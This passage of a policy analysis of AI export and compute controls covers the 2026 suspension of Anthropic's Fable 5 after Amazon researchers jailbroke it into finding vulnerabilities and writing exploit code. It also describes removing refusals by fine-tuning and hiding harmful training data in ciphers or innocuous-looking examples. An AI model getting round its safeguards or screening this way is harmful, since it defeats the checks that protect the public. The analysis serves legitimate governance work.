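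Researchers at Amazon found prompts that led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. After learning of their report, the US government ordered Anthropic on 12 June to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, and did not explain the security concern in detail.

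Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Nationality is easier to check under the remote-access rule, because a data centre has days or weeks to find out where a corporate customer is headquartered.

*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client notice from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, described the order as the first known American use of export controls on a particular leading model. The firm warned that blocking individual logins might not be enough to comply, because a company's internal software might automatically send foreign employees' requests to the model, and other services might still route traffic to it. Indirect access can therefore be a problem for model developers, as it was for Amazon when Shenzhen University ordered through a reseller.

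Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and said that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks, if applied as a general standard, would stop nearly all new releases. When it later tested other models on the same problems, several weaker ones, including its own Opus 4.8 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same exploit. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior government official instead blamed Anthropic's response to the problem and said it had damaged trust.

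Anthropic's tests are strong evidence that the suspension did not keep the abilities in Amazon's report from anyone. Officials could still reasonably have worried that a jailbreak might expose other abilities. Fable 5 shares its weights with Mythos 5, so a complete bypass of Fable 5's safeguards would have given the public something close to Mythos 5. Anthropic said no tester had found a bypass that broad, but it expected that someone eventually would.

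On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. The same day OpenAI announced that, at the administration's request, it would limit its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that OpenAI did not want this to become the usual process. Earlier that month President Trump had signed an executive order allowing the government to vet the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Participation was voluntary, and the government was still working out the details.

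The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless programming requests. DW reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to promises from the company. According to Cyber Security News (2026), Anthropic promised to look for and report security risks, work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and disclose malicious use of Fable or Mythos.

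The government also runs a "trusted partner" programme, whose members can use the most advanced models before the public does. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reported that outsiders had little idea how the programme worked.

The government could stop access within hours and restore it 18 days later because Anthropic, unlike Moonshot with Kimi K3, had kept the weights.

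### Five cases

The two controls cover different people. The table shows what each can do in five situations.

| Situation | Compute access control | Model access control |
|---|---|---|
| A user asks a hosted model for dangerous help | No effect | Works unless the user finds a jailbreak |
| Someone fine-tunes a downloaded open-weight model | No effect in practice | No effect |
| A restricted company trains a large model | Works if the company needs to rent American chips abroad | No effect |
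| A laboratory trains on its own chips | No effect | No effect on training, only on release |
| A company trains on another model's outputs | Little effect | Some effect while the company collects the outputs |

Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a weapon doesn't rent any chips. A 10,000-token answer from DeepSeek-V4-Pro would take about 10¹⁵ FLOP to generate, or one second on a single H100 at peak speed. The cloud provider could not pick out that second in a busy service, and it could stop the conversation only by cutting off every other user too. The model's developer can refuse the request or close the account. Anthropic suspects that no developer can yet prevent jailbreaks completely. It tries to make them narrow or hard to find, and it keeps Fable users' data for 30 days so that it can investigate those that succeed.

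The developer loses this control when people run the model themselves. Suppose someone downloads an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters and fine-tunes it to stop refusing dangerous requests. The training data is 100 million tokens, or 20,000 examples of 5,000 tokens each. The rule of thumb for training compute gives:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (100 × 10⁶) = 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

On one server with eight H100s, at 40% utilisation, this takes:

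4.2 × 10¹⁹ ÷ (8 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4) ≈ 13,300 seconds

That is about 3 hours and 40 minutes. At $2 per chip-hour, the rental costs $59.

The server's 640 gigabytes of memory can hold the weights but not everything full retraining normally requires. So the person would probably leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of additional ones, which also takes about a third less computation.

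Even the full 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP is 2.4 million times below a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and 24,000 times below the cut-off that Seferis and Fist suggest for reporting large jobs. The server has about 1% of the capacity at which the remote-access rule applies. A provider that checked every customer's identity could at least give investigators a name later, but someone who owned a suitable machine would leave no such record.

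The developer has no say either, because nothing passes through its servers. It can act only before it publishes the model. Shevlane mentions methods for making a model resistant to fine-tuning, but anyone with a copy can keep trying to defeat them.

A thief with the unpublished weights of a closed model would be in a similar position. *Anthropic suspends access to Fable and Mythos models* (2026), an article by the law firm Bristows, suggests that a thief would need the resources of a large corporation or a state to run a leading model. That seems too optimistic. If the model were the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, its 1.6 trillion parameters would take up 1,600 gigabytes at one byte each. They would fit on 24 H100s, which cost $48 an hour at the same price. A criminal group would not need the large data centre required to serve millions of people. Bristows also points out that open models often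 match leading closed ones several months later, so some attackers may be able to wait for an open model instead of stealing a closed one.

Compute controls are much better suited to cases where a restricted company wants to train a large model, because the training requires thousands of chips for months. Model controls don't affect the training, since the company is making its own model. If the company depends on renting American chips abroad, a licence requirement may delay the training or limit the model's size, despite the gaps described earlier.

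Such a delay also makes model controls elsewhere more useful. Anthropic's vetting of Mythos users would achieve little if another company published an equally capable model without safeguards.

No outside provider can refuse compute to a laboratory that trains on its own chips, and controls on a model can't take effect until the model exists. The June order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so a government can restrict who uses a model inside a company. But the order could name Fable 5 and Mythos 5 only because Anthropic had finished them.

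A company can also train its model on a better model's answers, a method called distillation. Suppose it collects a million answers of 2,000 tokens each and uses them to fine-tune its own model with 70 billion parameters. The fine-tuning takes 8.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about three days on the same server, and costs roughly $1,200. The answers would cost more, $50,000 at an assumed price of $25 per million tokens.

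The developer of the better model has the best chance to prevent this, because a million requests have to pass through its servers. It can limit how much each customer uses and look for questions that seem designed to collect training material. But a determined company can divide its requests among many accounts, much as it might divide a training run among providers. Once the company has the answers, the developer can't take them back. If the better model has open weights, the company can generate the answers itself.

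Distillation also weakens compute thresholds. A company that distills an existing model gets some of the benefit of an expensive training run without repeating it, and its own training may stay far below any threshold. Ansari found that the European Union, the United States and Britain had no independent technical way to check whether developers were avoiding thresholds through distillation or fine-tuning.

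Neither control can stop a person from fine-tuning an open-weight model or a laboratory from training on its own chips. Such laboratories are easier to regulate than people who fine-tune, because a government can identify the few companies with enough chips to train a leading model.

### Fine-tuning on the provider's machines

A hosted fine-tuning service, which Shevlane expected developers to offer, combines control over the model with control over compute. The customer uploads examples of the behaviour it wants. The provider screens them, runs the training on its own chips, tests the result and keeps the new weights. The customer then uses the fine-tuned model through an API.

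For instance, a hospital could train a model to write discharge letters in the hospital's style without having a copy of the model. The provider would know which model it was training, on what data and with how much compute, without having to infer this from power use or network traffic.

Screening the data is affordable. If a model of the same size as the one in training reads all 100 million tokens once, it needs only a forward pass:

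2 × (70 × 10⁹) × (100 × 10⁶) = 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

This adds a third to the compute used for training, and a smaller classifier would add much less.

Screening can still miss harmful training data. A customer could write harmful examples in a cipher that the model learns during training, or use examples that look innocent one at a time but together teach the model to comply with any request. The provider therefore has to test the altered model as well as the data. It can also keep filtering requests and answers after training, and withdraw the model if a problem appears.

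The model and the chips may belong to different companies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Anthropic's models on their cloud platforms, and Anthropic had to restore access there separately after the June suspension. If a fine-tuning service ran one company's model on another's chips, the companies would have to agree on who screens the data and who can switch the model off.

Hosted fine-tuning works best as a control for models whose weights the developer has not released. If the weights are open, a customer who wants to avoid screening can download them and fine-tune the model on an ordinary server rented for $59.

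The Senate's version of the Remote Access Security Act might not cover managed platforms like these, although their providers have the most information and could enforce conditions most easily.

### Chips and weights in one rule

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the US government tried to control chips and models together. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required licences worldwide for exports of advanced chips and of the weights of the most advanced closed models. The bureau reasoned that a hostile country could get a dangerous model by training one or by obtaining someone else's weights.

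It made broad exceptions for 18 close partners, including Japan, Germany and Britain. For most other countries, the rule limited the number of chips:

| Who could receive chips | Limit in TPP | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One company, without a licence | 26.9 million a year | 1,700 |
| One country, through ordinary licences | 790 million in total, 2025–2027 | 50,000 |
| One approved data centre company, in each country | 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5.1 billion in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |

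The bureau set the limits for approved companies about a year behind the clusters it expected developers to need for the most advanced models. It kept the stricter controls on China and other countries under a US arms embargo.

The control on weights applied to closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP. The bureau would normally have refused a licence to export these weights to destinations outside the group of partners, because anyone who obtained them could copy them and send them anywhere instantly.

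Several provisions connected the chips to the models. If a company trained a sufficiently large closed model abroad on chips covered by US export controls, the controls covered the model's weights too. Companies in partner countries that received chips under the main exception had to promise not to rent companies outside those countries enough compute to train such a model. Because cloud customers leave with the weights, the bureau told American providers to treat it as a warning sign if a customer with a parent company outside the partner countries wanted to train a covered model, and to ask whether the customer planned to export the weights. If the customer exported them without a licence, the provider could be held partly responsible.

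The rule left foreigners free to use American models through apps and APIs. The bureau wanted them to benefit from the models without getting the weights, which is the basic idea of structured access. The June 2026 order was much stricter on this point, since it stopped foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 even on Anthropic's servers.

The bureau exempted open-weight models because it judged that their benefits outweighed their risks for the time being. It knew of none trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. People could also fine-tune an open-weight model without bringing it under the control if they used no more than 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP or a quarter of the compute needed to match the best open model, whichever was greater. The fine-tuning job described above could have used 480,000 times as much compute and still been exempt.

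Closed models weaker than the best open model were also exempt, since nobody would need to steal them. The exemption was sensible, but it meant that the control on weights would have covered fewer models each time a developer released a stronger open model.

The rule would have directly restricted only one of the five situations in the earlier table, a company training a large model on American chips. It would not have stopped dangerous requests to hosted models, small fine-tuning jobs, an American laboratory training models in the United States, or people collecting a model's answers for distillation. Its main addition was to make it harder to legally move a finished closed model to another country.

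Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. That month, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule that introduced the current controls on remote access formally removed most of what remained of the earlier rule, including several of the licence exceptions and the export classification for model weights. The government kept an exception for companies that develop and manufacture chips, and its worldwide jurisdiction over advanced chips made abroad with American technology.

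Removing the AI Diffusion Rule probably changed little in practice, because the government had already stopped enforcing it. But the government no longer has a general licence requirement for model weights, and the classification that the warning to cloud providers depended on is gone. If a Chinese company trains a closed model on rented chips in Malaysia, the data centre may need a licence for its chips. The company would not need a licence under the old classification to transfer the weights to China, although other export rules could still apply.

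## Privacy, competition and who decides

To enforce rules like these, a provider has to learn something about its customers and be willing to turn some away. Suppose a drug company rents 2,000 AI chips. The provider already knows the company's identity and billing totals, and has some hardware telemetry. The company's code and data would show what the model is for, but they might also contain patients' records and its most valuable secrets.

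### Searching a customer's data

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches by the government, which usually needs a warrant to read private files. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, argues that a law making cloud companies inspect customers' encrypted data could violate it. The argument has four premises:

1. A provider that inspects data because the law requires it acts for the government.
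2. Customers who encrypt their data can reasonably expect it to stay private.
3. They keep this protection even though the data is on someone else's machines.
4. They do not consent to inspection just by accepting the provider's terms.

The Fourth Amendment restricts private companies only when they act as the government's agents. Courts have often had to decide whether a company was doing so in cases about child sexual abuse images. Federal law requires online companies to report such images if they find them, but not to look for them, and several appeals courts have held that companies that search voluntarily are not government agents. By the same reasoning, Lu thinks the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would not have made cloud providers government agents, because they would only have had to report training runs they knew about. A duty to search training data would be different, because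 the large cloud companies are not known to read that data now and could hardly claim to be searching it for their own business reasons.

Two appeals courts have held that investigators went beyond a company's own search when they opened files that only software had flagged, but two others disagreed. A provider can reduce this legal risk by having a person check each flag before reporting it.

On the expectation of privacy, Lu compares encrypting a file to locking a briefcase. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption is more like writing in code or a foreign language, which the Fourth Amendment has not traditionally protected. Critics reply that an outsider can learn a language but cannot guess a modern encryption key. Courts have not settled the question for cloud data, but the Supreme Court has become more protective of digital records. In 2018 it protected mobile phone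 location records even though phone companies held them.

People usually lose privacy protection for information they give to a company. In 1979 the Supreme Court held that the police did not need a warrant to get the numbers a person had dialled, because the phone company recorded them for its own business. Lu compares compute purchases and usage logs to those dialled numbers, but compares encrypted files to the conversation.

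Courts disagree about whether users consent to a search by accepting a provider's terms. One held that a OneDrive user had, because Microsoft's terms let it examine and disclose his files. Another held that customers could still expect privacy in their emails, although their internet provider's terms allowed it to read them. Lu found no explicit statement in the terms of Amazon, Microsoft or Google that they would monitor content for law enforcement. But they could add one, so the premise that users have not consented is the easiest for a provider to remove.

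The Fourth Amendment argument is strong for an American company's encrypted data but much weaker for the foreign customers that American rules mostly target. In 1990 the Supreme Court held that the Amendment did not protect a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico from a search by American agents. A Chinese company with no presence in the United States probably couldn't rely on it either.

### Making a provider break its own encryption

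Lu also argues from the provider's rights under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people and companies say things. Courts are lenient about required commercial disclosures that are factual, uncontroversial and not too burdensome. A report that a named customer used 5,000 chips for 60 days should pass easily. A report that the customer's model could help with cyberattacks requires a judgement that the provider often cannot make with any certainty. A court might therefore apply a stricter test to rules that require such judgements, as the 2024 proposal did.

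Lu objects most to a law that would make providers build a backdoor, which is software that gets around their own encryption. Many customers hold their own keys or use confidential computing, so the provider cannot read their data. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order requiring Apple to write software to bypass the security on a gunman's iPhone. Apple challenged the order, but the FBI got into the phone another way and the court never fully resolved the dispute.

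In Lu's view, a cloud company's encryption software expresses its public promises about privacy, so a law forcing the company to write code that breaks those promises would compel speech. The government would then have to show that the law served a compelling interest and went no further than necessary. Lu doubts that it could, because a backdoor would expose a huge amount of innocent data in order to find a few dangerous models, and the people training those models could add their own encryption.

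The weakest step in Lu's argument is treating the software as speech. Courts distinguish code that expresses ideas from code that only performs a function, and some scholars put much encryption software in the second category. The two appeals court rulings that Lu relies on most concerned encryption code in academic settings, whereas a cloud company would be writing a tool for internal use. The court that issued one of those rulings also later withdrew it. Lu's point that a backdoor would affect far more people than the Apple order is more persuasive, but it supports a First Amendment claim only if a court first accepts that the code is speech.

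### How much does a provider need to see?

Heim and colleagues want providers to base their checks on non-confidential data, and call direct access to customers' code and data unacceptable. Lu accepts that governments can require reports of compute use, so their positions are closer than they first appear.

| What the provider examines | Question it can answer | Could the US government require a report without a warrant? |
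|---|---|---|
| Identity | Who is the customer? | Yes |
| Billing totals | How large could a training run have been? | Yes |
| Hardware telemetry | Was the customer probably training a model? | Probably, though courts have not decided |
| Code and data | What was the model for? | Probably not, if the customer encrypted them |

Telemetry is the hardest case. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that some of it could expose details of a customer's data. They think providers who want to count one customer's operations at each numerical precision should explain this clearly in their terms of service. In 2001 the US Supreme Court held that police conducted a search when they measured the heat coming from a house to learn what was happening inside. Measuring a server's power draw is similar in some ways, but the provider owns the server and needs the readings to maintain it.

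Heim and colleagues are probably right that ordinary readings are enough to tell training from inference. But the classifier trained on MIT's data could also distinguish ten kinds of AI model, and a customer might reasonably consider its choice of model a secret. A provider should therefore collect only the readings it needs for the question it has to answer.

Lu's warning about code and data is right, and Heim and colleagues would not extend monitoring to them anyway. This leaves a gap in any rule about dangerous abilities, because chip-hours do not show whether a model can help with cyberattacks. Lu accepts that monitoring becomes less useful as regulators receive less information. A government that wants to know about a model's abilities would do better to ask the developer, and use the cloud provider's records to check that the developer has reported all its large training runs.

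### Data protection in Europe

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects information about people rather than companies, so it covers little in a report that a French start-up used 5,000 chips for a month. The identity check raises more privacy questions because it collects the names, birth dates and home addresses of the start-up's owners.

The provider needs a legal basis for collecting these details, can keep them only as long as necessary and normally has to tell the owners how it will use them. A legal duty counts as a basis only if it comes from EU law or the law of a member country, so an American provider could not rely on an American KYC rule for this basis. It might argue that it has a legitimate interest in obeying the rule, but it would have to weigh that interest against the owners' rights.

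Training data often contains personal information. A cloud company normally processes such data only on its customer's instructions. If it searched the data to check whether the customer was dangerous, it would be using the data for its own purposes and would need a separate legal basis.

Sending the owners' details to the US government is even harder. The EU's highest court has struck down two successive arrangements for transferring personal data to the United States because they did not protect Europeans' privacy well enough. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could instead report to the government of the allied country where the customer is based. A French regulator would then receive the start-up's details and could share some of them with the United States under an agreement between the two governments.

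### When the provider is a competitor

Suppose a start-up wants to rent 20,000 of Google's chips to train a rival to Gemini. If a screening rule made the start-up declare its plans, Google would learn roughly how large the model would be and when it would be finished. Google's researchers could use this information if it reached them.

Google could also ask for more documents, or pause the run over an unclear classifier result. At $2 per chip-hour, a month's pause on 20,000 chips would lose it about $29 million in rent. A company might give that up to protect a much larger business in AI models.

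The opposite problem arises when a provider has invested in its customer, as Amazon has in Anthropic. Both companies benefit if the customer's models improve quickly, so the provider has a reason to overlook violations. Heim and colleagues warn that such partners have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports.

Screening may also strengthen the largest providers. Shortly before President Biden's executive order of October 2023, the technology blog Interconnected argued for treating cloud providers like banks. The United States has more than 4,000 banks but only a handful of cloud providers that matter for AI, and most of these already meet strict standards because banks are among their customers. But the blog also predicted that new duties would help these companies compete against smaller ones, and noted that Microsoft and OpenAI had been promoting the idea.

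A high compute threshold would spare small providers and most customers from identity checks. But a start-up renting enough chips to train a leading model would still be checked, and it is likely to compete with the provider's own laboratory.

Fixed criteria would help more. If the law required providers to hold every order above a certain size until a regulator approved it, Google would have no decision to make. Fixed criteria are harder to write for telemetry because someone has to judge what looks suspicious, and publishing the exact cut-offs would help customers evade them.

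Heim and colleagues want any power to stop training to come with an appeals process. Appeals have to be quick to be of much use, because a start-up whose account is closed by mistake for a month can't recover that time when the provider reopens the account.

The most effective remedy would be to let an independent body decide. The start-up would send its plans to that body, and Google would learn only how many chips it was allowed to supply. Google would still provide the measurements and could exaggerate a rival's activity or hide a partner's, so the body would need to be able to inspect data centres. Heim and colleagues also suggest protecting whistleblowers, licensing providers and restricting the partnerships that create the strongest incentives to collude.

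European competition law might protect the start-up's plans. In November 2025 the European Commission opened two investigations into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds should count as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act. Gatekeepers may not use their business customers' non-public data to compete with them. By June 2026 the Commission had not designated any company as a gatekeeper for its cloud services, and the two investigations did not cover Google's cloud.

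### Who can cut off a foreign customer?

A provider's own right to stop service comes from its contract. Bristows describes a study of AI vendors' standard terms by the Cloud Legal Project at Queen Mary University of London. Many vendors could end a contract whenever they liked and suspend service where the law required it. They often treated a government order as force majeure, an event outside their control that excused them from providing the service, but the customer usually still had to pay. Large customers can sometimes negotiate better terms, such as proper notice, a quick return to service and the right to leave without a penalty.

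Heim and colleagues think the US government would need new powers to make providers stop an American customer's training run. The government has more power over foreign customers, because the president can restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency. A European customer of an American cloud provider could therefore lose service through a decision made in a country where it cannot vote and may have difficulty appealing.

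The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), proposed on 3 June, is partly a response to this risk. Three companies from outside the EU hold more than 70% of the European cloud market. European providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered. The Commission says the dangers of this dependence include embargoes, sanctions and foreign laws that give governments access to data. Nine days after the proposal, the United States ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. That order concerned models rather than rented chips, but it applied to allies too, so the Commission's concern is realistic.

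The proposal would create four "Union assurance levels" for cloud services sold to public bodies. All public bodies would have to buy services that meet at least level 1, which providers could assess for themselves. Levels 2 to 4 would require independent audits. National governments would decide which activities in areas such as defence, policing and justice need these higher levels. At level 3, the Commission could accept a foreign-controlled provider if its home country had safeguards against unauthorised access to data and disruption of service. The Commission also wants to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years.

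A private European developer could still train its models on Amazon's chips. But the Commission expects regulated industries to follow the public sector's choices, and more European capacity would give other customers an alternative to American providers. If the United States alone screened customers and cut some off, some of those it wanted to monitor would probably move to European clouds.

Moving would only partly protect them. A French cloud company might still use American chips, and the remote-access rule shows that the US government can set conditions on chips in foreign buildings. The French company could perhaps keep its existing cluster running after an American provider had to stop service, but it might not be able to buy another.

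The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act is still a proposal. According to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing updated in November, several European organisations support it, while others, mostly from outside the EU, consider it discriminatory. Peters (2026) made that objection in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*, written for the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group. Irion and Warso (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, have the opposite concern. They expect the act to preserve the status quo, partly because it treats dependence on foreign clouds as an information security risk. Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that members of the European Parliament want the act to give Europe more control over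 essential technologies and help its own industry grow.

### Common rules

If all the main countries required the same checks, customers could not avoid them by switching to a provider in another country, and providers would not lose business by carrying them out. Common rules could also spare providers from conflicting duties. For example, the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets US authorities demand data that American companies store abroad, even though another country's privacy law may forbid those companies to hand it over.

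The Financial Action Task Force, which Egan and Heim use as a model, can pressure countries that ignore its standards because those countries risk losing easy access to American banks. Heim and colleagues discuss a similar "club" for compute, whose members would let other countries buy advanced chips only if those countries adopted the checks.

Most governments want to stop money laundering, but they disagree about how dangerous AI is. A sceptical government might use lax rules to attract data centres, much as Ireland used low taxes to attract multinational companies. The club would also work only while its members made the best chips, and it could damage the American chip industry by shrinking its market.

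Trust is another difficulty, because intelligence agencies would be very interested in records of who trains which models. A 2017 Chinese law requires companies to assist the country's intelligence services. Heim and colleagues also cite a Microsoft report showing that the US government used its surveillance powers in 2022 to demand access to at least 42,000 accounts.

A narrower agreement seems more achievable. Countries could agree on thresholds and on what providers must record, while each government decides what to do about customers in its own territory. This would require governments to trust each other's regulators, so it would probably have to start among close allies.

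### A university flagged by mistake

Suppose a Dutch university rents 1,000 H100s from Google for 60 days to train a weather-forecasting model. At 40% utilisation, the run will take about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is 2% of a 10²⁶ threshold but above the cut-off that Seferis and Fist suggest for reporting large jobs. On day 40, Google's monitoring system detects regular transfers to a partner university that is training a similar model with another provider. It flags the two jobs as possible parts of a much larger run, although the universities are only exchanging forecasts.

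At $2 per chip-hour, the cluster costs $48,000 a day. A week's pause would waste $336,000 and leave 13 days to finish before the booking ends and another customer takes the chips. If Google lets the job continue for three days while it investigates, the university will use about another 10²³ FLOP, or 0.1% of the threshold. Google should therefore ask questions before it stops the job. It could also block the transfers for a few hours, which would interfere with a shared training run but do little harm to two separate ones.

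Given these costs, a reasonable timetable might be:

| Time after the flag | Who contacts the university | What it should be told |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours, before any pause | A named member of Google's compliance staff | Which rule is involved, which transfers caused the flag and what evidence would clear it |
| 3 days | The same person, after reviewing the evidence | The decision, the reasons for it, how to appeal and whether a government has received a report |
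| 7 days | An independent reviewer | The result of any appeal and what Google must do to correct a mistake |

Google also develops weather models, so its compliance staff should not share the university's answers with Google's AI researchers. The compliance staff can also keep the system's exact cut-offs secret, since the university can explain its transfers without knowing them.

Banking law would be a poor guide to when cloud providers should tell customers that they have been reported. American law bars banks from telling customers that they have been reported as suspicious, because a warning could help criminals escape. Similar secrecy may make sense while investigators look into a shell company with unknown owners, but there is less reason for it with a university, which cannot disappear overnight. Any customer will also notice if its servers stop, so a provider cannot keep a shutdown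 secret.

The GDPR would not help the university much either. It gives individuals some protection against fully automated decisions that seriously affect them, but it doesn't extend this to organisations. A researcher who had rented the chips in their own name might be able to use that protection. The university would need its contract, or the law that requires the monitoring, to give it a right to an explanation and an appeal.

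If the university clears itself, Google should extend the booking by any days it lost, without charge. Google should also tell every government or provider that received the flag that the university has been cleared. Otherwise the university could be refused chips elsewhere because of a suspicion it has already disproved.

Google could not reverse a suspension that the US government had ordered. It might not be able to explain the suspension either, since the government might tell it as little as the June order told Anthropic about the security concern. The US government should therefore give its reasons to the university, or at least to a Dutch regulator that could challenge the order on the university's behalf. The US and Dutch governments would need to agree on this before the university's servers stopped.
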